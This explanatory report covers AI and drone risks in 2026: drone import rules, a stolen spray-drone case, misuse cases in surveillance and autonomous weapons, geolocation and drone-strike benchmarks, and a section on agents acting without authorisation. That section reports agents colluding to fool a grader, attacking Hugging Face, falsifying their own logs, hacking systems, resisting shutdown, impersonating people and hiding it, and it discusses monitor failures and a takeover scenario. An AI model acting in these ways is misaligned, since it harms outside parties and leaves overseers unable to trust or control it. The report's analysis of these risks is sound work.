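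The United States is also moving to restrict drone imports. The Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, has proposed banning the import and sale of foreign-made "military-grade" drones, a category that would include any over 55 pounds. Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 3,800 comments. Many large farm drones would presumably fall into that category because they are heavy and foreign-made. The concern here is who made the drone, so the ban would cover heavy foreign camera drones as well as foreign sprayers, but not American-made sprayers.

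### How serious is the risk?

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought remote-controlled helicopters in the 1990s but was unable to use them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans feared that terrorists would use crop dusters, and a theft in New Jersey revived that fear in 2026.

On 24 March, thieves took 15 spraying drones from a shipping company. The High Side, a national security newsletter, reported that the FBI was alarmed. It quoted a retired agent, Steve Lazarus, who thought the alarm was justified and stressed that these were industrial machines, not hobby drones. The United States was at war with Iran at the time, which added to the concern.

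Workers at a trucking company's warehouse about an hour's drive away noticed the drones and called the police, who recovered all 15 on 27 April. The workers said that someone had dropped the drones off on the day of the theft and that the drones had apparently sat there since, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Theft and Recovery of Multiple Spray Drones* (2026).

Even after the recovery, Vincent Martinez, a former counterterrorism official at the Department of Homeland Security, said that such drones could pose a "substantial threat" over a populated area. He told Fox News, in *Stolen chemical-dispersing drones could have facilitated 'action against the homeland'*, that the main question was whether the thieves wanted money or planned an attack. The manufacturer, Ceres Air, replied that "at no point was there a risk of unauthorized use", because its drones have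 several layers of control, including secure activation. Martinez believes a skilled person can get past such protections. He now works for a security company, and Ceres Air sells the drones, so both have a commercial interest in what the public believes.

The known facts fit an ordinary cargo theft better than a planned attack. The drones were valuable goods in transit, and anyone planning an attack would probably not have left them untouched for a month where warehouse staff could see them. But the police have not explained the motive, and their investigation was still open after the drones were recovered.

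The FBI's deputy director, Chris Raia, has given a broader warning about drones in general. He said that it was "only a matter of time" before battlefield-style drone attacks reached American soil, and that he worried most about a person acting alone, according to Small Wars Journal's *FBI Warns Battlefield Drone Tactics Are Coming Home* (2026). He could draw on the common use of armed drones in current wars. His warning is weak evidence about spraying drones because they have no comparable record.

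The best argument that people overstate the danger is this lack of cases. Farms use hundreds of thousands of spraying drones, and the crop-duster attack that Americans feared in 2001 has not happened in the 25 years since. But 25 years without an attack cannot rule out one that happens once in several decades, and such an attack could be terrible. Neither Martinez nor Lazarus gave a probability, and the theft is not enough to estimate one, but it does show that someone can acquire the vehicles without a licence or export permit.

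### The vehicle and the material

Even if a future AI model could fly any farm drone perfectly, the drone's tank would contain only what somebody had put in it. The ability to fly a drone does not give an AI dangerous material to carry, and scores on tests such as Drone-Bench do not indicate whether it could obtain any.

Governments control drones and the dangerous materials they could carry separately. The Australian Department of Defence's *2024 Update to Defence and Strategic Goods List* (2024) has one entry for toxic agents and another for aircraft, including unmanned ones. The EU's list also implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons regardless of how they are delivered. Someone who gets hold of a drone still faces every control on the material. In the New Jersey case, police reported recovering drones and spray systems, and nothing in their account suggests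 that the thieves had a dangerous substance.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much improvements in AI could raise the overall risk. Suppose that, among people who want to carry out such an attack, 1 in 100 could obtain and operate a suitable vehicle and 1 in 1,000 could obtain the material. If the two chances are independent, 1 in 100,000 could do both. If AI and cheap drones let all of them obtain and operate a vehicle, the figure would rise a hundredfold to 1 in 1,000. It could not rise further as long as controls on materials remained as effective. In reality the chances are not independent, since a well-funded group would be better at both, so the increase would probably be smaller.

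AI may also make less difference to spraying or dropping material than to finding and following people. Many farm drones already fly themselves over a field, and a farmer can learn to use one without a chatbot. Developers have to test separately whether a model can control machines and whether it could help someone obtain a dangerous material.

Strict limits on the vehicles would mostly affect farmers, who own nearly all of them. Controls on the most dangerous materials affect far fewer people, because protecting a crop such as rice doesn't require those materials. Vehicles and hazardous materials are most likely to be found together at spraying businesses, which lawfully keep both aircraft and pesticides. After the New Jersey theft, their trade association reminded members of its security measures and gave them a hotline for reporting anything suspicious.

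Parcel delivery has a similar division of work. Software that plans a delivery usually has an address and a weight but no information about what is in the box, so checking the contents is up to the people who accept and load it. Because people load the drone, an AI agent that took it over without permission could send it to the wrong house, but only with the cargo already on board.

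## How are people using AI for surveillance and armed drones?

Governments and their contractors already use AI models to choose whom to watch and to learn more about them. The best-documented cases used phone data and social media, not drones. A few groups have also used models to write software for weapons, including a swarm of armed drones.

### What Anthropic found among its own users

A company that runs an AI model can investigate what its customers ask for, which police and journalists usually cannot do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes ten cases of surveillance and six of work on conventional weapons among operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of the surveillance cases involved people working from China or for its interests, and four involved Iran. One involved a consultant in Mali, and another involved a commercial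 vendor whose likely customers were in the Gulf.

A Malian consultant, who was probably working for the state intelligence service, used Claude to write software that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The software produces a written file on the owner of any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the software does not require one.

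In one Chinese case, a single operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and private citizens, work that would once have taken a team of analysts. In another, a police academy student had Claude name ten private citizens for what Chinese security services call "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude refused at first but complied when the student tried again. A local security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. An Iranian unit used Claude in analyzing 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts.

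One of the six weapons cases, and none of the ten surveillance cases, involved a drone or a robot. In that case, Anthropic describes a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, who began building software in May 2026 for a swarm of drones that would explode on their targets. They designed it so that a model on board could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without a human decision. The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* points out that it is unclear whether the drones ever flew, and that Anthropic's safeguards did not stop the project immediately.

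The other weapons cases ranged from torpedo defence to buying restricted goods. A group in Yemen came closest to a working weapon. It used Claude to write rocket guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. In a separate hacking case, Russian spies used AI to break into companies that supply drones and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also got access to live video from other people's cameras.

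### Bans, and what they could not undo

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to each operation, updated its detection systems, and in many cases passed information to governments and other companies. The bans ended the users' access to Claude, but the Malian platform kept working because it runs on the government's own computers with other models. The group in Yemen had also already built simulation tools that do not depend on Claude.

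Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had moved to open models when the company's safeguards got in their way (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). All the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic publishes only summaries of the conversations. It chose these cases because they were notable and new, so nobody can use them to estimate how common such misuse is. Anthropic also has limited knowledge of what happened outside Claude. For example, it could not verify the Russian drone team's claim to have government funding, and it has only low confidence that a person who tried to recruit informants in Syria was a contractor rather than a Chinese state officer.

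Anthropic also has a political interest in the subject, because it campaigns for controls on chip exports and accounts of misuse by China and Russia support its argument. But it also admits embarrassing failures. For example, its safeguards did not stop Claude from writing reports on dissidents over many sessions. One case has some outside support, because the commercial vendor's product resembles one that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in a leaked brochure in 2023.

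### Why cost has protected people

Most people are hard to find because someone would have to spend hours searching through photographs, posts and purchased data, and few people are worth that effort to anyone. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on the same day as the threat report, argues that much of the information intelligence agencies need is already online or for sale, and that the expensive part has been the analysts' time.

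To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst takes ten hours to locate one person and costs $50 an hour. With a budget of $1 million, a security service can look for 2,000 people, so it will choose those it considers most important. If a model can do the same work for $5 a person, the budget covers 200,000 people, and the service hardly has to choose. A dissident who hides carefully would still have some protection, but people who were safe only because the service considered them unimportant would have much less.

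According to Klein, AI has so far made state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. In nearly every case that Anthropic describes, the targets belonged to groups that the same governments had been watching for years. But a government can watch many more people within the same groups. The files on private citizens as well as cardinals suggest that this may be happening, although a few cases cannot establish a trend.

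The time and effort that surveillance takes are much less of a deterrent to someone with a personal obsession. A man looking for his former partner may willingly spend every evening on the search, so an AI model helps him mainly by providing skills he lacks.

Anthropic measured how much time AI could save an investigator, using invented social media posts from two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. Models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and who would interest an investigator. A typical batch had about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Reading a thousand such batches would take one person more than a year of full-time work, while one copy of the model could assess them in about eight days. The posts were somewhat artificial,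 so Anthropic uses the accuracy scores to compare models, not to estimate how well they would do with real people.

### Locating people from photographs and posts

Anthropic ran two other tests on real material whose origin it knew. In the first, models had to say where each of 6,000 social media photographs was taken, using only their own knowledge. In the second, models read a week of posts from 2010 by each of 1,697 Twitter users and had to locate each user's home, which Anthropic defined as the place where the user posted most. In this test, models could also search the web.

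| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs placed within 1 km | Posts: median error | Simulated drone strikes on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km | 20% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km | 0.7% |

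No people were tested on the same photographs, so Anthropic made a rough comparison with results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street scene is. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 kilometres. Players could also look around in each scene, so the comparison shows only that the best models are probably in the same range as the best players or better.

Half of the guesses were off by more than the median error of 37 kilometres. A circle with that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres, roughly a thousand times the area of the hillside in the missing-hiker example. A guess accurate to within 1 kilometre is far more serious, because it narrows the search to about 3 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of that hillside. Mythos Preview was this accurate for nearly a quarter of the photographs, but these scores do not show whether a user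 could tell the good guesses from the bad ones. A photograph also shows only where someone was when they took it, which may have been on holiday years earlier.

The share of photographs placed within 1 kilometre is therefore a better measure of danger than the median error. On that measure, Kimi K3, from a Chinese developer, did almost as well as Opus 5, although its median error was twice as large.

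For 135 of the Twitter users (8%), at least one of six models guessed a location within 1 kilometre of their home. Anthropic thinks 23 of those were mostly lucky guesses, which leaves 112, or 6.6%. Someone with only one of the models would locate no more people than this, and probably fewer. But the models had only a week of posts, and many people have years of posts online. Anthropic also suspects that the limits it set to protect the users' privacy lowered the scores, and it is cautious about removing them to test this.

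To check that the models were not remembering this old collection of posts, the researchers gave them some of the users' pseudonyms without the posts. The models did no better than if they had always guessed New York City.

### Guiding a simulated drone to a vehicle

Anthropic also tested, entirely in simulation, whether models could write software that steers a small drone into a vehicle. The test showed the software which vehicle to hit, so the model did not have to choose a target. As in Drone-Bench, the model wrote the program and did not fly the drone itself. It could study each launch and improve its code before the next one.

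Each model had 540 launches, spread over nine settings of varying difficulty. Opus 5 hit the vehicle in 20% of its launches and Kimi K3 in 1.6%. Opus 5 reached 80% on the easiest setting, but no model consistently solved the hardest ones. These percentages include the first launches, when a program might barely work, so someone who kept only the last version of Opus 5's code might do better than 20%. Two other tests of simulated drone software gave a broadly similar ranking.

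Anthropic considers the results a lower bound, because a real group would have internet access, people to help the model and real test flights. That is plausible for a well-equipped group, but simulation can also overstate a model's ability, as it did with Claude Fable 5's navigation software in Drone-Bench. Anthropic did not measure how much a model helps a person who already has some skill, which would be more useful for judging risk. It also reported results only for its own models and open-weight Chinese ones, so the scores do not show how models from OpenAI or Google would perform.

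The gap between Opus 5 and K3 was much wider here than with photographs. For now, a ban by a closed model's developer probably hinders someone who wants guidance software more than someone who wants to locate people, since an open-weight model is already a fair substitute for locating people.

### Scout AI's strike on a truck

Scout AI, a Californian start-up, sells software that lets a commander direct drones and ground vehicles in ordinary language. Scout AI (2026) describes a demonstration with real machines in central California. A commander stated an objective, and the company's model, Fury, drew up a plan and submitted it for approval. Fury then instructed an off-road vehicle and several drones, changed the instructions as the situation developed, and assessed the damage. According to Jacobs, the vehicle brought the drones to the area, and one drone found an unoccupied test truck and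 blew it up.

Scout AI says that a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision", while Jacobs writes that the strike happened without human intervention in real time. Both can be true, because the commander approved the plan before the drones set off and one of them identified the truck later. So a person apparently chose the kind of target to destroy, and software then identified this truck as the target. The press release does not specify how much time the supervisor had to stop the drone after it found the truck. If it was only a few seconds, approving the plan was the last decision a person could make carefully.

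Scout AI's film shows that the system worked at least once but gives no failure rate. The company also claims that Fury can run mixed fleets and operate with poor communications, but one successful mission is little evidence for that. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, which draws on the company's material, raises the possibility that such a system would generate plans unrelated to reality and persist in carrying them out. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Jacobs's source that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably.

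At the time, Scout AI estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it could be deployed. In April 2026 the company raised $100 million, according to Intelligence Community News. That month, a reporter visited a US base where the company was training Fury to drive off-road vehicles, according to a summary by OODA Loop. Fury is supposed to be used for logistics first and autonomous weapons later. Neither account confirms that anyone has used it in combat.

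### How much soldiers delegate in Ukraine

Current Ukrainian attack drones do less by themselves than Fury did in California. According to Anthropic, a human operator locks on to the target and onboard software flies the drone the last few hundred metres. Anthropic mentions this in passing and did not investigate it, but it fits what Steckler and GovAI found about the limits of drone autonomy in war. This software does one narrow job and works without a chatbot.

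| System | What a person decides | What software decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian attack drones | Which target to hit | How to steer over the last few hundred metres | In use |
| Scout AI's Fury | The objective, and whether to approve the plan | Which machines go where, and whether a vehicle is the target | Company demonstration |
| The Russian team's swarm | The mission | Whom or what to attack, and when to detonate | Simulation and tests on circuit boards |

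The evidence that a system works is weaker when it leaves more to software. An army that trusts software to steer a drone for a few seconds has not agreed to let it choose whom to kill, but each success may make it easier to justify giving software more control.

Governments and developers also disagree about how much to delegate to AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes how the company's talks with the US Department of War broke down in early 2026 over two uses of Claude that Anthropic wanted to exclude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then said he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. In an earlier statement, Anthropic had argued that some uses undermine democratic values or are beyond what today's AI can do safely and reliably. The dispute shows that the department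 would not accept these exceptions, but it is not evidence that the department was using Claude for either purpose.

### From the battlefield to the town

People can use AI to find someone in peacetime in almost the same way as in war. The photographs and posts in Anthropic's tests came from ordinary people, and some of the surveillance cases involved peaceful cities, such as Vancouver. A landlord, an employer or an abusive former partner could use the same abilities on a smaller scale. None of the ten surveillance cases involved a private person acting alone, but that is weak evidence that such use is rare, because Anthropic was looking for notable operations and a stalker who asks a few questions about one woman's holiday photographs may look like any other user.

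Much less of the military drone work carries over to civilian settings. Armies automate the last part of a drone's flight partly because an enemy may jam the link to the pilot, which is rarely a problem over a suburb. Anyone copying such an attack against a neighbour would also need explosives. Armies can accept losing many drones and occasionally hitting the wrong vehicle, but a police force that did the same in a town would soon face lawsuits and public anger.

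Combining the two abilities would be harder than the separate scores suggest. If a model correctly placed someone to within 1 kilometre in a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the search area would contain about 16,000 people. Even if drones could film all of them, the false-match rate used earlier would give about 16 false matches and at most one correct one.

The physical part of surveillance also still takes a lot of work. If a government used a model to find the homes of 1,000 people and then watched each home by drone for an hour, it would need 2,000 flights and about four working weeks of battery changes, using the batteries from the earlier rescue example. It would learn only what happened outside each home during that hour.

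Drones do not appear in the surveillance cases, probably because a state that can collect data from every mobile network in the country has a cheaper way to follow people. One of the Iranian cases combined phone tracking with cameras that read number plates. Private individuals have no such access, and their nearest substitute may be a cheap drone with software that an AI model wrote. The people most likely to add drones to AI surveillance in a town may therefore be those with the fewest other ways to watch someone.

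## Could an AI use robots without permission?

An AI agent that already has access to a connected drone could plausibly misuse it today for a single flight. Running many machines for months against their owners' wishes would be much harder, because people would have to go on charging and repairing them without noticing anything wrong. In either case, five conditions must all hold:

1. The AI pursues something its operators did not authorise.
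2. It gains access to machines.
3. It controls them well enough for the purpose.
4. Someone or something keeps the machines charged, repaired and connected.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The evidence for the first condition is strong, because AI agents repeatedly entered real computer systems without authorisation in 2026. None of the publicly reported incidents seems to have involved a robot or drone, although a minor case could easily go unreported.

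### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The largest incident began as a test of hacking skill. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on practice targets, each agent supposedly cut off from the others. The test's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together to try to fool the program that graded the test. When one leading agent ran low on computing budget, it passed its work to a successor, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

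Researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators concluded that the main purpose was to find out how the marking program worked, whereas early press reports said the agents were after the answers to the test. OpenAI's report in August called the actions unintended and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In both accounts, the agents had no aim beyond passing the test.

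The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. The extent of the falsification is uncertain because the investigators did not have every record and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the ones they had.

Anthropic then searched its own tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In one case, a model downloaded user data from a company and deleted records. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside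 systems.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. It still found no sign that they had any goal beyond the assigned task. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers re-ran that test from various points.

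The first review covered 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. The rate is probably this low partly because most of the runs gave the model no opportunity. When Anthropic recreated a situation that did, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The models correctly described the situation as simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems. Still, a company whose AI has run its robots without trouble for a year may have learned little about what the AI will do when something is misconfigured.

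In all of these tests, the models were told to hack something, and Anthropic's models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. A few cases began with more ordinary requests. In June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* describes an Australian man who reportedly asked an agent to get him into a busy Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation.

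Those two cases are the most relevant to robots because roof inspections and deliveries are also ordinary requests. An agent that would cancel a stranger's booking to finish its task might also launch a drone that nobody had told it to use.

Clearer instructions sometimes remove the problem, which is the best evidence against the first condition. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a software test in which a Gemini model sometimes resisted being shut down. The model resisted in a misguided attempt to finish its task, and it stopped resisting when the instructions gave shutdown priority.

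Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a demonstration in which a model patrolling a room with a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown after it saw a person press the shutdown button. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. This is the closest example to an AI using a robot without permission, but the researchers staged it and had given the model permission to control the dog.

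An AI that plans an unauthorised act doesn't always carry it out. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed in November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but had never run them.

### Getting access to machines

An AI agent could plausibly gain access to a robot without permission, because agents have already entered computer systems without authorisation and some robots take orders from computers connected to the internet. But entering a company's database does not give an agent control of the company's vehicles. Many machines are also beyond the reach of any software, such as a drone stored in a case with its battery removed.

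An agent is more likely to misuse a machine that someone has already connected it to. In August, Anthropic began a trial of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices in laboratories and factories. Its partners include the drug company Genentech and the robot maker Universal Robots, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic designed the standard for safe operation, and scientists would benefit from being able to use equipment from different suppliers. If the standard succeeds, agents will have lawful access to many more machines.

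Loris Degioanni, the founder of the cybersecurity company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task, a tool or a login. He thinks much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps in its instructions. If he is right, the typical unauthorised flight would start with an authorised task rather than a break-in. For example, an agent with permission to inspect one roof would also inspect the neighbour's because nobody had told it where to stop.

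### Controlling them well enough

How well a model controls a robot depends on how much the robot's own software does. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models on several kinds of robot, mostly in simulation. Moving a legged robot's joints directly would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made less than one, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model chose its next move. Even with the pauses, no model got a humanoid robot up from the floor.

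When a ready-made walking program handled a robot dog's legs, the models only had to choose its direction and speed. The best model scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. The models did badly when they had to remember the layout of a place, track the robot's position or plan a long series of moves without feedback.

An agent's failure to move a robot's joints well offers little reassurance, because commercial robots generally come with software that keeps them upright. The navigation scores matter more. They suggest that in mid-2026 an agent could send a robot dog across a room more dependably than through an unfamiliar building. Similarly, in Anthropic's drone test, Claude's software could follow a person around an office but not get from room to room.

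Mobile robots are the ones people already trust to work alone. Rivière and Denain's review of robotics for Epoch AI found that autonomous robots already deliver food in several cities, but that robots do not yet do most industrial and household tasks commercially. An AI agent could therefore misuse robots for surveillance or transport well before it could use them to build or repair anything.

### Keeping them charged, repaired and connected

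A single unauthorised flight needs no upkeep, because the owner has already charged the battery. But the machines need people to keep them running for weeks. In the earlier example of a rescue team with twenty drones, changing the batteries took 20 hours of work for every six hours of searching.

An AI that wanted to do without those people would need robots that could repair other robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) is an index of how well today's robots could perform American jobs, and it suggests that this is a long way off. The index covers about 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) breaks down the finding that robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks:

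| Where robots can do the task | Share of physical tasks |
|---|---|
| Nowhere yet | 26.3% |
| Only in places built for the machine, such as assembly lines | 49.8% |
| In less specialised places, which range up to public streets | about 24% |

Driving and warehouse jobs score high on the index, while general repair jobs score low because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled places. Anthropic also estimates that robots become able to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. At that pace, halving the share they cannot do would take about 34 years. The pace could change quickly if AI improved robots' handling of objects. The estimates of what robots can do now are based partly on the judgement of Anthropic's own model, Claude.

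However, an AI using someone else's fleet would not need repair robots if the owner's staff kept maintaining the machines without knowing how the AI was using them. Upkeep would depend mostly on whether the staff found out. Workers at a delivery depot, for example, charge whatever drones come back in the evening. They would notice a missing drone but might not notice an extra stop.

### Stopping it in time

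Organisations were often slow to notice the software incidents. Anthropic identified its first three cases in late July, though the earliest dated from April. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. The fourth case happened in January and came to light in August. The Australian government has criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the break-in at its website.

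Hugging Face detected the attack itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). But its systems were compromised from 11 to 13 July, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

Monitoring has since improved. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the kinds of behaviour seen in its incidents. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true.

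Robots, especially noisy drones, are easier to notice than software, but physical acts can be over quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, while a small drone's battery lasts around 30 minutes. An owner who discovered an unauthorised flight the same evening would have reacted much faster than most of the organisations above, but still too late to stop it. People who saw the drone might not report it, since an unauthorised flight by a delivery company's drone looks the same as a delivery.

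### Combining the five conditions

A simple way to estimate the chance that all five conditions hold is to multiply their probabilities. If each has a 50% chance, the result is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This method is correct only if the conditions are independent, which they are not. The table shows how much the result changes under other assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Chance that all five hold |
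|---|---|
| Each condition has a 50% chance, and all are independent | 3% |
| Future models are equally likely to be strong (90% for each condition) or weak (10% for each) | 30% |
| Each condition has a 50% chance, but staff who look after the machines stop the AI 90% of the time | 0.6% |
| The agent already runs a working fleet lawfully, so only the first and last conditions are in doubt, at 50% each | 25% |

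In the second row, each condition still has an average chance of 50%, but the conditions tend to hold or fail together because they share a cause. A model that is better at operating robots is probably also better at gaining access to them and avoiding detection. If models turn out strong, each condition has a 90% chance of holding, so the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If models turn out weak, that chance is almost zero. The average is about 30%, roughly ten times the result of multiplying the five 50% chances together.

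The third row shows an effect in the other direction. Upkeep brings people close to the machines, where they may notice that something is wrong. This would limit a long operation with many robots much more than a single flight.

A company that puts an AI agent in charge of its drones gives it the access, suitable controls and maintenance crew it would need to use them without permission. The only remaining safeguards are the model's own behaviour and the company's supervision, and the company may supervise the model less as trust in it grows.

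The risk also grows with the number of opportunities. If an AI had a 3% chance of using a robot without permission on each of 100 independent occasions, the chance of it doing so at least once would be about 95%. Real occasions are not independent, because many companies use the same few models, and a fault in one model could affect all the companies using it in the same week.

### People as an alternative to robots

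For most physical work, an AI with money would do better to hire people than to buy robots. The index finds that robots can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of all job tasks. Physical work takes up 46% of working hours, according to El Español, so robots are the cheaper option for less than 1% of it. Hand packing is one exception, since a robot costs $45,400 a year and a person costs $49,000. A robot that does the work of a welder, cleaner or dishwasher costs roughly four to six times as much as the person. Anthropic estimates that if prices keep falling at their past rate, it will take 40 years for robots to become competitive on 10% of tasks.

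These costs do not apply to an AI that uses somebody else's robot without paying, but they limit how many robots companies will buy, and therefore how many are available to misuse.

An AI could also meet several conditions at once by hiring a person. A freelance drone pilot has a drone, charged batteries and the skill to fly it, and would probably not ask who wanted photographs of a roof. But people can become suspicious, refuse, or tell the police what they were asked to do.

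There is not much evidence that an AI can recruit people against its operators' wishes. During its unauthorised activity, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, but all of them failed and it found a free workaround. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a Mythos model had used fake accounts mimicking real people to gain access to an online service. The model then tried to hide what it had done, according to Anadolu. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. The case shows that a model can pretend to be a person online, which would help it to hire someone, but it does not show that a model can persuade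 a stranger to do a physical job.

An AI might gain the use of people and machines without recruiting anyone or seizing any robots. In one scenario that safety researchers discuss, AI agents secretly take control of computer systems inside an AI company, while its staff keep supplying computing power and building better models. Governments and armies come to depend on those models, and robots matter only at a late stage, if at all.

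### How worried should people be?

The index and the findings of Rivière and Denain support the view that robots are a late bottleneck. An AI could not build and maintain its own machines today, however good it was at hacking. This is a much stronger argument against the risk of a lasting takeover than against the risk of a single unauthorized flight, which needs only one working drone.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that serious losses of control have already begun. He points out that OpenAI's agents took over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. According to Hindustan Times, he told an audience in November that such events have so far happened "in cyberspace" but could easily happen in financial markets. The market example is consistent with the idea that AIs would take over robots later than other systems, because an agent can trade shares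 without any hardware of its own.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that AI racing beyond human control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". He suspects AI companies of using these incidents to advertise how powerful their products are. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, by contrast, points to the growing number of incidents. They can both be right, since agents may cause more trouble over time without becoming impossible to stop.

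Others expect ordinary engineering and institutions to contain such attempts. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, a scholar of technology law argues that AI agents do not "go rogue". The scholar says computer scientists have known for decades that software with a goal and no stated limits will try every available option, so the companies could have prevented the incidents and should answer for them. There is some evidence that companies can withhold a model when they find a problem. Live Science reports that OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks.

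The scholar's argument explains the incidents well, but it is less convincing as a reason not to worry. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew they had to isolate the agents they were testing, and both failed to. A small company that rents out delivery robots will probably have fewer engineers looking for such mistakes.

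## What can stop a dangerous command before a machine moves?

An AI model can refuse a dangerous request, but in recent tests with robot arms, models often carried out acts they had refused to describe in a chat. Software and hardware outside the model can block commands more dependably, but they can only enforce rules written in advance, such as a boundary or a speed limit. A drone can do a lot of harm in a town without breaking any of those rules.

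### Refusal by the model

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, November 2026) presents ArmedAgent, a set of 36 tasks for AI agents that control a robot arm by writing programs. In some tasks, a normally harmless request is dangerous because of the scene, such as turning on a cooker under an empty pot. In others, the user asks for something harmful, or the agent finds a stranger's instructions in an email or file it has to read for the task.

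The three models tested, all from OpenAI, never refused or asked for confirmation. They reached an unsafe outcome in 72% to 94% of episodes, depending on the model and how much it reasoned before acting. In the remaining episodes, they attempted the harmful task but failed. GPT-6 Astra had both the lowest rate and the highest, which came when it reasoned most. Since it never refused, the extra reasoning apparently just made it better at completing harmful tasks.

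These percentages appear to come from only 17 tasks with a hidden danger, 8 with a malicious user and 11 with a stranger's instructions, so a single task can change the malicious-use score by more than 12 points. Much of the malicious-use category consists of drawing or writing offensive things, which injures nobody. Some unsafe outcomes involved no movement, because the benchmark also counts harmful changes to the robot's settings. Sun and Zhang ran five tasks on a real arm, once each. The agent completed all five, but three were offensive drawings. An arm fixed to a table is very different from a drone, and the published examples do not include following or filming anyone.

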